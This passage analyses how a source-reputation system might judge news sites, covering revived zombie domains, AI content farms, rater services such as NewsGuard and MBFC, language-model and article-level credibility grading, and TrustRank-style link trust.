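Some revivals are crude enough that a simple comparison of the site's old and new subjects would catch them. The Southwest Journal, a Minneapolis neighbourhood paper, closed at the end of 2020. Slashdot's *Zombie Newspaper Sites Rise from the Grave* describes its domain as later carrying articles about raw chicken and bitcoin casinos, alongside a few old Journal stories under invented names. The former domain of Iowa's Clayton County Register switched to investment articles. *How a former Iowa newspaper’s name was hijacked to produce AI-generated clickbait* (2024) relates, from reporting in Wired, that one byline there had 30,845 articles.

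Some new owners of old domains imitate the earlier site. 404 Media's *A beloved tech blog TUAW is now publishing AI articles* reported that the new owners of The Unofficial Apple Weblog, a defunct technology blog, ran its old articles through a summarising tool and republished the results under the names of former writers. A site's own archive is therefore poor evidence of its past, and a system should rely on copies that others made at the time.

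An operator can also buy a publication that is still running, in which case the registration needn't lapse and the archive has no gap. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*, investigated Brown Brothers Media, which bought established publications on subjects such as space travel and parenting and then published many thousands of AI-generated articles a month across them. The company had claimed over 50 million page views a month in 2025. Harrison Dupré and Christian reported at the end of September (*That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, 2026) that it had halted publication after the investigation.

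Even the names of real staff are weak evidence of continuity. Deck (2026), in *Are AI bots running these Philadelphia and New Jersey news sites?*, summarised an investigation by the local outlet Billy Penn into several news sites in the region. On one, centraljersey.com, the author pages of at least three journalists included stories they had not written.

### Google's policy on expired domains

In March 2024 Google added expired domain abuse to its spam policies. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) defines it as buying an expired domain and reusing it mainly to manipulate search rankings, with content of little or no value to users. Its example is a casino site on a domain that once belonged to a medical site. Offending sites may rank lower or disappear from results, and an owner who receives a manual penalty can ask for a review. Google allows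 new, original sites on old domains if they are meant to serve people.

The policy depends on the buyer's purpose, which is hard to establish. John Mueller, who represents Google to website owners, told an audience that "We need to be super cautious," according to Search Engine Journal. He said that people do revive old sites honestly and that websites change owners.

Google has since widened its sources of evidence on expired domain abuse. In May 2024 it added the offence to its public spam report form, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Report Spam Tool Adds Site Reputation & Expired Domains Abuse* (2024). It also added the offence to its guidelines for the people who rate its search results, according to Affiverse's *Google overhauls spam definitions in major search quality update* (2025).

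Outsiders can't easily measure how well any of this works. The clearest failure was in Google Discover, the feed of suggested articles on phones, where fake news stories got tens of millions of views in a week. Search Engine Land's *Google Discover fixing fake AI spam problem* reported the theory that spammers were exploiting the trust attached to expired domains, and quoted Google saying it was working on a fix. PYMNTS's *AI Fake News Found Its Perfect Home in Google Discover* reports that Google has deployed the fix, but that enforcement still lags because operators may have moved on by the time anyone identifies a cluster of domains.

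Google also released four general spam updates between March and September 2026. Rijo (2026) lists them in *Sites breaking Google spam rules face lower rankings in two-week window* and notes that Google did not name a category of spam or a share of affected searches for the September update. Nobody outside Google can tell how much the four updates concerned expired domains. Manach's list more than doubled after he gave the 8,300 figure, which is at least a weak sign that the business is still profitable.

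### Working out a site's effective age

A reputation system can check whether a domain's operator has changed without having to determine the motive. The domain's effective age is the time since the last change of operator that the evidence shows.

1. Collect the registration date, the first certificate, the archive captures and whatever the system's own crawler has stored.
2. Look for breaks in ownership, hosting, language or subject. Treat a period in which the site was offline, or showed only a placeholder, as a break in ownership.
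3. Restart the clock at the most recent break.
4. Compare outside copies of the site from before and after the break, and restore the earlier years only if they show that the same publication carried on.

For the last step, good evidence would be captures a few weeks apart that show the same working staff, the same kind of stories and the old articles still at their old addresses. The system should restore the earlier years in full if the probability that the site still has its original operator is high, perhaps 90%, and otherwise not at all. Multiplying the years by that probability would let old domains in too easily. A twenty-year-old site with a 10% chance of still having its original operator would get credit for two years, which is longer than any probation considered so far.

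#### The Ashland Daily Tidings

*Free press* (Haas, 2024), an investigation for Oregon Public Broadcasting, describes a real case in detail. The Tidings was a local newspaper in southern Oregon, founded in 1876. Rosebud Media bought it in 2017 and closed it in January 2023, and its domain became inactive. Almost immediately, a site with the paper's name appeared, listing eight reporters who published a new story every few days.

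| Event | Break | Effect on the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to Rosebud, 2017 | Ownership | Restarts, but archived pages should show a local newsroom still covering Ashland, so the system restores the earlier years |
| Closure, January 2023 | Site goes offline | Restarts |
| New site, 2023 | New staff, wider subject | Stays restarted, because the old newsroom did not carry on |

In November 2024 the Tidings name was 148 years old, but the site's effective age was under two years. The site said that Difference Media, a company founded in Texas to promote Christian music, had acquired the paper in 2021. But Difference Media told Haas that it owned no newspapers, and Rosebud still owned the Tidings in 2021.

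The subject test alone might have missed this takeover, because the new site still covered Oregon. Some of its stories closely matched, with slightly altered wording, those of Ashland.news, a local outlet run by the former Tidings editor Bert Etling. An automatic comparison could have mistaken the change for a local paper widening its coverage. The staff list was much better evidence, but somebody had to check it. Haas tracked down the people named on it and found that several were real journalists whose identities the operators had stolen. One of them, Joe Minihane, lives in Britain and had visited Oregon once, on holiday.

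Effective age also gets the comparison with Ashland.news right. Etling's outlet announced its launch in December 2021, so in November 2024 it was nearly three years old. Its domain name was much younger than the Tidings', but by effective age Ashland.news was about a year older. Ashland.news even has one of the newer domain endings that Hounsel and colleagues found to be more common among disinformation sites.

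But the procedure would not have kept the fake Tidings out permanently. Even the 192-day probation, counted from the closure, would have ended in the summer of 2023, more than a year before Haas published. The site was still adding articles almost daily in January 2025 (Chávez and Haas, 2025, *The case of the zombie newspaper in Southern Oregon*). Restarting the clock removes the trust the operator gained by buying the name, but the system still has to check what the site publishes. A combined score can also subtract points for the attempt to fake the site's age.

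### Honest sites that lose their history

Any rule strict enough to catch the fake Tidings will also reset the age of some honest publishers' sites. Sales are the most common trigger. In October 2024 the family-owned EO Media Group announced the sale of its roughly dozen newspapers in Oregon and Washington, and a system that reset a site's age at every change of owner would have treated them all as new on the same day. A redesign can also trigger a reset if the paper moves to a new host and changes the addresses of its old articles, because the captures from before and after no longer match. So can a community paper's switch from English to Spanish as its readers change. When papers merge, the successor may take a new domain with no history, while the old one becomes available for anyone to register. The Clayton County Register became part of a merged paper called the Times-Register, and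 the investment articles appeared at the Register's former address.

Checking archive continuity can correct many of these errors, but some of the best-established newspapers now have the least complete archives. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that more than 340 American local news sites, many owned by the largest newspaper chains, limit the Internet Archive's access. Publishers do this largely because they worry that AI companies will take their work from the archive. A system should record the resulting gaps as missing data, not as breaks in continuity, and check its own crawl history. If the publisher also blocks the system's crawler, somebody may have to look the newspaper up in a library catalogue or telephone the newsroom.

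When a newspaper is sold, the simplest remedy is to restore its age if both buyer and seller have publicly confirmed the deal and the newsroom is still in place. Public confirmation isn't enough on its own. Brown Brothers Media announced at least one of its acquisitions in a press release, as an honest buyer might, but what followed included thousands of AI-generated articles. The restored age should therefore be provisional for some months, and the system should check the staff list and the number of articles a day before making it permanent.

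## Rating a source by its record and its articles

A site's effective age shows how long its present operator has been publishing, but an operator can publish bad articles for ten years, so a reputation system also needs to judge the articles themselves. Professional raters can examine an outlet, a language model can rate it from its name, or software can grade its articles one by one. For a site that launched last month, there is little evidence for any method except grading the articles.

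### How professional raters score a site

Researchers mostly use two rating services. NewsGuard, which produced the content-farm count, has analysts check each outlet against nine criteria. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates an outlet's political leaning and the accuracy of its reporting.

NewsGuard's nine criteria add up to 100 points, and a site earns either all of a criterion's points or none. On the scale the company has published for years, a site earns 22 points if it does not repeatedly publish false content and 18 if it gathers and presents information responsibly. Correcting errors and separating news from opinion earn 12.5 points each, and avoiding deceptive headlines earns 10. The last 25 points are for disclosing who owns, runs and writes the site and which items are advertisements. A score below 60 marks a site as unreliable, according to *Current engagement with unreliable sites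 from web search driven by navigational search*.

A deceptive site can pass this test. Suppose a rater fails the Kalamazoo Beacon on ownership, leadership, named authors and the separation of news from opinion. The Beacon loses 30 points and still scores 70. It falls below 60, to 52, only if the rater also decides that a paper with 16 stories about one candidate does not present information responsibly.

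MBFC scores factual reporting on a ten-point scale where higher numbers are worse, so a site with 7 or more is rated "low" or "very low". Anyone who combines the two services' scores has to reverse one of the scales first. MBFC also categorizes outlets by political bias and rates their overall credibility as low, medium or high.

Both services work best on outlets with a long record. A rater can check whether a ten-year-old newspaper corrects its mistakes, but a five-week-old site may not have made any yet, or none that anyone has noticed.

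### How far the raters agree

In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (2023), Lin, Lasser and colleagues collected ratings from six sources for 11,520 sites.

| Rating set | Sites rated |
|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 8,178 |
| An academic set by Lasser and others | 4,767 |
| MBFC | 3,216 |
| Iffy index (unreliable sites only) | 1,388 |
| Ad Fontes Media, a company that charts news outlets | 283 |
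| Professional fact-checkers in an earlier study | 60 |

Every rating was first converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The correlations between pairs of rating sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 means two sets line up perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Raters with different criteria therefore mostly put sites in a similar order.

They agree much less about where to set the cut-off. If a system applied NewsGuard's cut-off of 0.60 to every set, it would reject 80% of the sites the fact-checkers rated and 29% of those Ad Fontes rated. Much of this difference arises because the fact-checkers rated mostly poor sites. Raters can also disagree sharply about individual sites. Common Dreams, a left-wing American news site, got 0.75 from MBFC and 0.03 from the fact-checkers.

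To merge the sets, Lin and colleagues first predicted each site's missing ratings from the ratings it did have. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of ratings that best preserves the differences between sites. The resulting score accounts for 68% of the variation in the ratings. Reuters scores 1.00, the New York Times 0.86, Fox News 0.53 and Natural News, a site known for false health claims, 0.00.

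Much of this score rests on predicted ratings. Excluding the Iffy index, the other five sets held about 16,500 of a possible 57,600 ratings for the 11,520 sites, so 71% were missing. Simulations suggested that the method recovers missing ratings fairly well, but it can only do so for a site that somebody has rated.

A system can easily mistake a missing rating for a good one. Because the Iffy index lists only unreliable sites, the researchers gave every site on it a 0 and every other site a 1. As a result, whatdoesitmean.com got a perfect Iffy score, although the fact-checkers scored it 0.00 and MBFC scored it 0.11. In a study of known outlets, this adds some noise that the other ratings can offset. A search engine that treated absence from a blocklist the same way would give a perfect score to every new content farm until someone listed it.

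### What the ratings miss

NewsGuard has grown since that comparison and now rates more than 35,000 sources, including television programmes and podcasts, but that is still small next to the number of new sites. The French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has listed about 20,000 AI-generated sites, most of them French, which is nearly twice the 11,520 outlets in the merged list. Rating organisations also need staff who read a site's language, so a new site in a smaller language will probably wait longer for a rating than one in English.

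Delay is the bigger problem when there is a deadline. The midterm network went online seven weeks before the election, and ChatGPT was citing it by the sixth week. A rater would have had to notice 37 small sites, investigate them and deliver the ratings to customers within about a month.

A rating can also become outdated when a site changes hands. Any rating of the Ashland Daily Tidings from before 2023 would have described a real Oregon newspaper, even after the domain began carrying stories by an impostor. When the evidence shows that a site has a new operator, a system should discard both the old rating and the domain's age.

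Even a current rating is an average over a site's articles. Lin and colleagues note that low-quality sites often reprint good material from agencies such as the Associated Press, so some pages on a badly rated site are accurate. A system loses little by rejecting those pages if it can find the agency's own copy.

### The dispute over NewsGuard

Rating a news source requires deciding what counts as good journalism, and in the United States that has become a legal fight. In November 2024 Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the competition and consumer protection agency, accused NewsGuard of leading advertising boycotts against conservative media. Later, as the FTC's chairman, he demanded records from the company going back to 2018. U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* describes what followed.

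The FTC's demand for records arrived in May 2025. That September the FTC approved a merger between the advertising groups Omnicom and Interpublic on a condition that NewsGuard says effectively barred Omnicom from using NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard sued in February 2026. In April the FTC settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis. They may no longer direct a client's spending according to views about the accuracy of news reporting or "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the client explicitly asks. The FTC then withdrew its demand, saying the settlement had made the records unnecessary. MediaPost's *FTC* (2026) reported that Havas, the last of the six largest groups, settled in June.

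The FTC argues that this is an antitrust matter. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson says that competing advertisers or agencies may have illegally agreed to use shared lists to withhold advertising from certain publishers. The demand sent to NewsGuard was one of seventeen still outstanding in the investigation, which he takes as evidence that the agency had not singled the company out. He adds that NewsGuard kept publishing throughout and that legal costs are a normal part of any investigation.

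NewsGuard argues that the government is punishing it for its opinions. It cites Ferguson's criticism before the investigation began, and says that complying with the demand had cost it more than 28% of its revenue from advertising services. Its court complaint (NewsGuard, 2026) quotes a Supreme Court ruling that it isn't the government's job to "un-bias" private expression.

The courts have not settled the matter. Judge Dabney Friedrich refused to block the FTC's measures while the case continues, because NewsGuard had not shown irreparable harm. NewsGuard appealed, and on 6 October 2026 the appeal judges also questioned its lawyer about harm, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. They do not appear to have ruled by early December. NewsGuard can draw some encouragement from a related case, in which another judge blocked a similar demand to Media Matters,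 a liberal group that monitors conservative media, after finding that the FTC had probably acted in retaliation (Chen and Moore, 2025, *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*). The FTC appealed.

Lin and colleagues offer a little evidence on whether NewsGuard's ratings lean left. NewsGuard was slightly harsher on Fox News than the other two raters, giving it 0.57 compared with 0.58 from MBFC and 0.61 from Ad Fontes. It was about level with them on Breitbart, a right-wing site, for which the three scores were 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. It was more generous to the New York Times, which got full marks from NewsGuard and a little over 0.80 from each of the others. But NewsGuard let the researchers publish only five of its scores, so these examples can't settle much. The comparison also can't detect a bias that all the raters share, which is the more serious version of the complaint.

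The settlements cover advertising agencies, and a search engine that decides on its own to use a rating is in a different position from competitors who agree to use the same list. Still, a system that relies on a single rater depends on that company's finances and legal position. The merged score was very similar with and without NewsGuard's ratings, which suggests that losing one rater would not much change the scores of sites that others had rated. The system would lose scores for sites that only that rater covered, however, and NewsGuard covered by far the most sites.

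Ratings from ordinary readers might avoid the argument about elite bias, but they may favour popular outlets. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking* (2025), annotators without journalistic training rated about 95% of mainstream outlets as trustworthy, while journalism experts judged 30% of the same group not credible. The paper attributes this to the outlets' popularity. If lay ratings mostly reflect familiarity, they are close to useless for new sites and would favour an operator who had bought a well-known name.

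### Asking a language model about a site's name

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about news outlets, so the easiest way to rate a site is to give a model the site's name and ask for a rating. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023; since updated) tested this with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. The models' ratings correlated at about 0.50 with those of human experts and at 0.79 with one another.

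The gap between those two numbers matters if a system averages the answers of several models. If nine models each correlate at 0.50 with the experts and their errors are unrelated, their average would correlate with the experts at about 0.87. Because the models correlate at 0.79 with one another, the average reaches only about 0.55, and adding more models would not raise it above about 0.56. The models probably learned from much of the same text, so they make many of the same mistakes.

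Larger models more often refused to rate obscure sites because they had too little information, while smaller ones were more likely to rate them incorrectly. A refusal is the right response for a new website, and the system should leave the site at its starting level of trust, since any honest newsroom that launched after the model's training would get the same response.

Models that do answer tend to guess from the words in the name. In *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026) give several examples. Asked about gooddaytemple.com, which MBFC rates as low in credibility, Meta's Llama 3.3 rated it low because it found nothing about the site. Google's Gemma 3 described the site as an established charity in Temple City, California, with a published address and board, and rated it medium. Llama also wrongly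 took migrationcenter.co.uk for a visa service and rated it medium.

Guessing a site's reputation from its name favors operators who choose misleading names, as the midterm network did. "Kalamazoo Beacon" sounds like a small local paper, and such a name costs no more to register than any other.

A model that reads the site as well as its name has more evidence, but prose style can still mislead it. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, compared three models with NewsGuard and MBFC and found patterns in how the models linked credibility to particular features of language. A content farm using a good model can reproduce a careful newspaper's vocabulary without following any of its practices.

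### Grading the articles without the name

Eldifrawi and colleagues built the Domain Credibility Evaluation Framework (DCEF) for sites with no reputation. It takes a set of dated articles, without the site's name, and processes them in four steps.

1. Llama 3.3 labels each article in four ways. It decides whether the article is factual, mixed or misleading by comparing it with what a Google search returns. It also decides whether the article is propaganda, whether it is politically biased and whether its headline is deceptive.
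2. Each article gets a weight based on its year of publication.
3. For each kind of label, the system adds up the weights and works out each label's share, such as the share of factual articles.
4. A decision tree, which is a short series of yes-or-no tests on those shares, rates the site as low, medium or high in credibility.

The decision tree learned from MBFC's ratings. The researchers assembled 300 sites, 100 at each level, with 25,141 articles between them.

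The weight of an article is

1 / (year of the newest article − year of this article + 1).

The researchers gave recent articles more weight because a site's standards can change. An article from the same year as the newest one has a weight of 1, one from the year before has 1/2, and one from nine years before has 1/10. Adding the weights raised accuracy from 83% to 88% when the researchers repeatedly trained the system on part of the data and tested it on the rest.

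When a site has few articles, one wrong label can change its rating. The researchers had five articles from act.tv, one from 2025 and four from 2016. The 2025 article had a weight of 1 and the others 1/10 each, so it made up 1/1.4, or about 71%, of the site's score. Llama labelled that article factual when it should have been mixed, which moved the site's rating from medium to high.

For a site less than a year old, the weighting usually does nothing, because every article is from the same year. But if a site launches in the autumn, its December articles lose half their weight as soon as it publishes something in January. Measuring age in weeks would fix this.

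The weight given to older articles falls too slowly when a domain is revived. Suppose someone buys a defunct newspaper with 1,000 articles from nine years ago and adds 50 new ones. The old articles have a combined weight of 100 and the new ones 50, so the previous newsroom's work still makes up two-thirds of the score. Grading only the articles published since the last change of operator would avoid this.

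#### How well it worked on unfamiliar sites

The most relevant test used 60 sites with articles published after Llama 3.3's release. DCEF rated 92% of them correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, rating the same sites from its own knowledge, got 56% right, compared with about 33% for guessing.

Only 30 of the 60 sites were new; the others were well-known outlets with new articles. DCEF made five errors, one of them on metro.co.uk, the site of an established British newspaper. It therefore made at most four errors on the new sites, an accuracy of at least 87%. With so few sites, the true figure could easily be several points higher or lower. All 30 had attracted enough attention for MBFC to rate them, which most new farms never do.

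The comparison with GPT-5.5 probably exaggerates the value of reading articles. In a separate test across the dataset, GPT-5.5 received up to five articles per site and still reached only 59%. DCEF also had an advantage because its decision tree had learned MBFC's cutoffs between low, medium and high from examples, while GPT-5.5 had to guess them. A model that put every site in the right order but was slightly stricter than MBFC would lose many points.

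In one round of testing, the researchers examined 11 errors and found none on sites with eight or more articles, so they recommend using more than eight recent ones. Some of the worst errors came from sites with a single article. For example, the data included one Fox News article, which was neutral and accurate, and DCEF rated the site high, although MBFC rates it low in credibility. Eight is a sensible minimum for an honest site, and a two-person equivalent of the Beacon could publish that many in under three weeks, but the number comes from sites that weren't trying to fool the system.

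### What accurate filler does to the score

The share of factual articles accounts for 57% of DCEF's decision, and the share free of propaganda for 29%. A content farm could do well on both by filling its site with accurate but worthless articles, such as rewritten weather forecasts and match reports. Its operator would gain little by faking page design, which had no effect on the decision, or the site's rank by incoming links, which had almost none.

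Prism News is a real example of the business model, though not necessarily of bad intent. IPR News' *Michigan’s newest newsrooms are AI machines built on others’ reporting* (2026) describes the company's network of more than 200 AI-generated publications. Its site for Grand Traverse County typically publishes two to six stories a day and credits them to almost 40 reporters who don't exist. The stories mostly summarise other outlets' reporting. Some contain errors, including one that put Traverse City in the wrong part of Michigan, but a grader would find most of them accurate.

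DCEF's factual check would probably favour a site that rewrites another newsroom's stories over the newsroom itself. The check searches Google for evidence, and for a rewritten story it should find the original, which agrees with it. A reporter who breaks a story about the school board has no such support, because nobody else has covered it yet. The researchers' "mixed" label covers articles with unverifiable information, so original reporting can lower a newsroom's score. That harms the new local sites that are most useful in counties without another news source.

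A content farm can also hide an occasional false article among accurate filler. Suppose a farm publishes 40 accurate articles and one false one every day. Its factual share is 98%. In the DCEF data, CBS Sports had 16 factual articles out of 18, or 89%, so the farm looks more reliable on this measure. A system that checks eight of the farm's articles at random has an 82% chance of finding no false ones. It would need to check about 120 to have a 95% chance of catching one.

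A system can make this much harder to exploit by checking the pages it is about to cite or the pages with the most readers, since the farm needs people to see the false story. It can also weigh one serious fabrication far more heavily than one accurate weather report, as an employer would if a reporter invented a source. This weighting will hurt an honest newsroom that makes one bad mistake, unless prompt corrections restore its score.

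Neither change would catch the Kalamazoo Beacon. It had 16 stories, double the researchers' threshold, and most sites in its network linked to sources such as voting records. DCEF labels each article separately, so its score depends on whether Llama identifies each one as propaganda. Llama scored between 0.72 and 0.84 on that task on three test collections, where 1 is perfect. The strongest evidence about the Beacon is that every story concerned the same candidate, which a grader that reads one article at a time can't detect. Counting who each site writes about would have caught it, but it would also flag some single-issue publications that are open about their purpose.

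### Detecting AI text

Many farms publish so much AI-written text that software can identify them without judging whether their articles are accurate. NewsGuard uses the Pangram detector this way for its list of farms, but its announcement gives no error rates for the detector.

A detector's random mistakes matter less when rating a site than when rating a single article. If it wrongly flags one human-written article in a hundred, it will hardly ever flag half of an honest site's articles by chance. Systematic mistakes are more dangerous. If the detector wrongly flags one writer's style, such as the formal English of someone who learned it at school, it may flag everything that writer publishes, including every article on a one-person site.

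The harder problem is that even perfectly accurate detection can reveal little about a site's honesty. NewsGuard notes that many legitimate outlets use AI to help with reporting. As that becomes more common, the likelihood ratio moves towards 1. The table extends the earlier illustration, in which the detector flags 95% of farms.

| Honest new sites flagged for AI text | Change in log-odds if flagged | Change in log-odds if not flagged |
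|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4.2 | +4.2 |
| 35% | −1.4 | +3.7 |
| 60% | −0.7 | +3.0 |

The penalty for AI text shrinks quickly as honest newsrooms adopt it, while human prose remains good evidence in a site's favour. But human prose is good evidence only if farms keep publishing text that the detector recognises. If they edit their output or copy human-written articles so that the detector flags only 60% of the farms, the bonus for an unflagged site in the middle row drops from 3.7 points to 0.7. Copying is easy, so a system shouldn't rely on the bonus.

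NewsGuard's definition of a content farm covers only sites that don't clearly disclose their use of AI. Prism's disclosure page says that people don't edit individual articles before publication, so the site may fall outside the definition even though its reporters are invented. Writing such a page takes an operator almost no effort, and someone who reads only a chatbot's summary of a Prism story won't see it.

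Human oversight is a better criterion than AI use, though it is much harder to observe. One test is to report a clear error and see whether anyone fixes it. Prism corrected several mistakes after IPR News contacted it about them. That counts in Prism's favour, but another newsroom had done the checking. A system could give more weight to errors that a site finds and corrects itself, as long as the system ignores trivial corrections, which an operator could easily stage.

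## Passing trust along links from known good sites

Links from other sites provide evidence separate from ratings and article grades, which depend on examining the site itself. An operator can publish anything on its own pages, but a link from an established newspaper normally means that someone there thought the page was worth pointing to. A new site that earns such a link could be credited with some of the newspaper's reputation long before a rater examines it.

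Search engines have relied on links since the late 1990s, and people have been faking links for about as long. Web spam has largely followed this pattern, with each signal working until spammers found an easy way to imitate it.

### Keywords, PageRank and link farms

Early search engines ranked pages mainly by how well their words matched the query. Spammers responded with keyword stuffing, filling pages with popular search terms, often where visitors wouldn't see them. This takes almost no effort but leaves detectable patterns. *Detecting Spam Web Pages through Content Analysis* (Ntoulas, Najork and colleagues, 2006) examined pages from a 2004 crawl by Microsoft's search engine and found that a page with 24 or more words in its title was more likely to be spam than not. Only 1.2% of pages had such long titles, so flagging them would have caught at most about a tenth of the spam.

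PageRank, the method on which Larry Page and Sergey Brin built Google, uses links instead. A page scores well if pages that themselves score well link to it. The score of a page p is

r(p) = α × [sum of r(q)/ω(q) over every page q that links to p] + (1 − α)/N,

where ω(q) is the number of links on page q, N is the number of pages on the web and α is usually 0.85. Each page passes on 85% of its score, divided equally among the pages it links to. Every page also gets the same small score, (1 − α)/N, whoever runs it.

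A link farm exploits the minimum score that PageRank gives every page. If an operator creates 1,000 pages that nobody else links to and points them all at one target, the target's score is 1 + 0.85 × 1,000 = 851 times the minimum. If the target links back to the 1,000 pages, part of its score returns to it, raising its score to about 3,070 times the minimum. Doubling the number of pages roughly doubles the target's score, and an extra page costs next to nothing. PageRank treats all pages alike, so it is one of the symmetric scores that an operator with many identities can inflate.

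### TrustRank

Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004), in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank*, proposed giving the free score only to a small group of sites that a person had checked. They relied on a pattern they called approximate isolation, which is that good pages seldom link to bad ones. The formula is

t = αTt + (1 − α)d.

Here t is the list of all trust scores, and T is a table that divides each site's score equally among the sites it links to. Trust enters through the list d, which divides a total of 1 equally among the checked sites, known as the seed set, and gives all other sites 0. The computer starts with t = d and applies the formula repeatedly, 20 times in the original work. PageRank is the same calculation with d spread evenly over the whole web.

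Trust weakens with distance because each link passes on only 85% of it. A link also passes on less when its site links to many others. Gyöngyi and colleagues reasoned that someone who links to a handful of sites probably chose them with more care than someone who links to hundreds.

Approximate isolation has exceptions. Spammers can post links in the comments of an unmoderated message board. They can also build a honey pot, a useful resource such as a copy of technical documentation, which attracts honest links and passes their benefit to hidden spam pages. A modern exception is Wikipedia, an obvious candidate for a seed, which has many references to French AI-generated sites.

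#### Choosing the seeds

A good seed leads to many other sites, so the researchers ran PageRank backwards. This method, called inverse PageRank, scores a site by where its links lead. The 25,000 highest-scoring sites included many spam sites. Some spammers had copied the whole Open Directory, a large hand-made catalogue of the web, and the copies linked to everything the original did. The researchers dropped every site that no major web directory listed, which left about 7,900.

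Gyöngyi then inspected the top 1,250 himself and kept 178 as seeds. He accepted only sites with a clearly identifiable authority behind them, such as a government body, a university or a company, because those seemed less likely to deteriorate. A system for judging local news would need different seeds, since few universities link to a town's newsletter. *Topical TrustRank*, a follow-up, also accounts for the subject of pages, which seems sensible for news because a link from a respected cookery site is poor evidence about election coverage.

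#### A worked example

Suppose a small web has one seed, S, which links to sites A and B. Site B links to two honest sites and a content farm that paid for its link. Nobody links to another honest site, which is new. With α = 0.85, the scores are as follows.

| Site | Calculation | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.15 × 1 | 0.150 |
| A and B (each) | 0.85 × 0.150 ÷ 2 | 0.064 |
| B's two honest links and the farm (each) | 0.85 × 0.064 ÷ 3 | 0.018 |
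| Honest newcomer | no links to it | 0 |

The farm scores the same as the two honest sites because the formula counts a sold link the same way as a recommendation. It also scores higher than the newcomer, which scores 0. If A linked only to the newcomer, the newcomer's score would rise to 0.054, three times the farm's. A new site's score can therefore depend on whether one editor happens to notice it.

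Seeds limit how much a link farm can gain. The farm can still link to its own pages and have them link back, but this multiplies its score by at most 1/(1 − 0.85²), or about 3.6, however many pages it builds. In PageRank the gain has no such limit. Even so, a factor of 3.6 would raise the farm's score from 0.018 to 0.065, just above A's. And B's score doesn't fall when it sells a link, because trust passes only forwards along links. Penalising B for a bad recommendation, as a careful sponsorship scheme would, requires an additional rule.

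#### The original experiment

The researchers used the index of AltaVista, then a major search engine, from August 2003. They grouped several billion pages into 31,003,946 sites and sorted the sites by PageRank into 20 buckets, each holding 5% of the total score. The top bucket contained 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million. Gyöngyi examined 50 sites from each bucket. He could use 748 of these 1,000 sites, and judged 613 to be good and 135 to be spam.

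The researchers then ranked all the sites by TrustRank and split the list into buckets of the same sizes. The top five TrustRank buckets contained almost no spam. Under PageRank, almost 20% of the second bucket was spam, and the share peaked at about 50% in buckets 9 and 10. Spam sites from the second PageRank bucket fell an average of seven buckets under TrustRank, while most good sites stayed roughly where they were.

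TrustRank was much less informative further down the list. In the top ten buckets, 86% of the sample sites were good, compared with 82% of the whole sample. Those buckets held 55% of the good sites, and these figures imply that they also held about 41% of the spam. Being in the top ten therefore has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.35, or +0.4 in log-odds, which is far weaker evidence than being in the top five.

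Gyöngyi both chose the seeds and judged the test sites, which the researchers acknowledged could have biased the results. He couldn't evaluate 43 sites, mainly East Asian ones, because he had no English translations. A seed set chosen by people who read only a few languages will probably cover other languages poorly.

TrustRank's most important limitation for new websites is that any site with no links from other sites scores 0, whether it is good or bad. This applied to 13,197,046 sites, 43% of the total. The researchers wrote that TrustRank can't separate good low-scoring sites from bad ones, but they did not think this mattered much because unlinked sites rank low in search results anyway. It matters more in a data void, where the only relevant page may come from an unlinked site.

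A system should therefore treat a score of 0 as missing information and leave the site at its starting level of trust. This fits what the researchers called the threshold property, under which a score above a certain value means that a site is good and a score below it means only that the site's quality is unknown.

#### Trust from seeds at Google

Google seems to use something similar. The US Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), notes that became an exhibit in the antitrust case against Google, describes PageRank as a signal of "distance from a known good source". It feeds a quality score that depends mostly on the site and hardly at all on the query. Another exhibit from the US Department of Justice puts the number of raw signals Google uses at over 100, and the judge in the case described PageRank as only one part of the quality score, according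 to PPC Land's *Google court ruling reveals quality signals derived from webpage content*. None of these documents identifies the sources Google counts as known good, or shows how much weight the signal carries for a site with few links.

### What a bought link costs

Google forbids buying or selling links to influence rankings, whether for money, goods or services. It also forbids excessive link exchanges, links created automatically by software and forum comments full of optimised links. Paying for a link is acceptable if the publisher labels it "nofollow" or "sponsored" in the page's code so that it carries no ranking credit.

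In the worked example, labeling B's paid link would reduce the farm's score to 0 and raise each of B's two honest links from 0.018 to 0.027. But this works only if B discloses that it sold the link, and a buyer who wants trust has good reason to look for a seller who won't.

The price of an unlabelled link should rise with the trust it carries. Links in comments and low-quality directories cost almost nothing, and a system that splits trust among all the links on a page will give them almost no weight. A link inside an article in an established publication costs more, because the publication risks a penalty and damage to its reputation. The farm from the probation example could pay up to $288 for a link if the system takes 60 days to catch it, but only $88 if it takes 20 days.

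An operator can also buy a link to one site and have that site pass trust to several others. This lowers the cost per site but also divides the trust. If the farm in the example linked to ten sister sites, each would receive only about 0.0015. An operator who wants only one site to look respectable for an election doesn't need to divide the trust.

### What a hijacked site does to the scores

Buying an expired domain, along with the links that still point to it, is often a better deal than buying a link. According to Practical Ecommerce, some buyers redirect the old address to another site. If B's owner let its domain lapse and an operator bought it, the operator would get a score of 0.064, about three and a half times the score the paid link provided. The operator could then remove B's links and send 0.054 to a single site of its choice. The two honest sites that had depended on B would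 fall to 0.

A hijacked seed would be worse. In the example, whoever took over S would control all the trust. With 178 seeds, each supplies about 0.6% of the total, so losing one does limited damage, though that share would still be a large gain for one operator. Seeds therefore need regular rechecking, and somebody should watch their registration records between checks.

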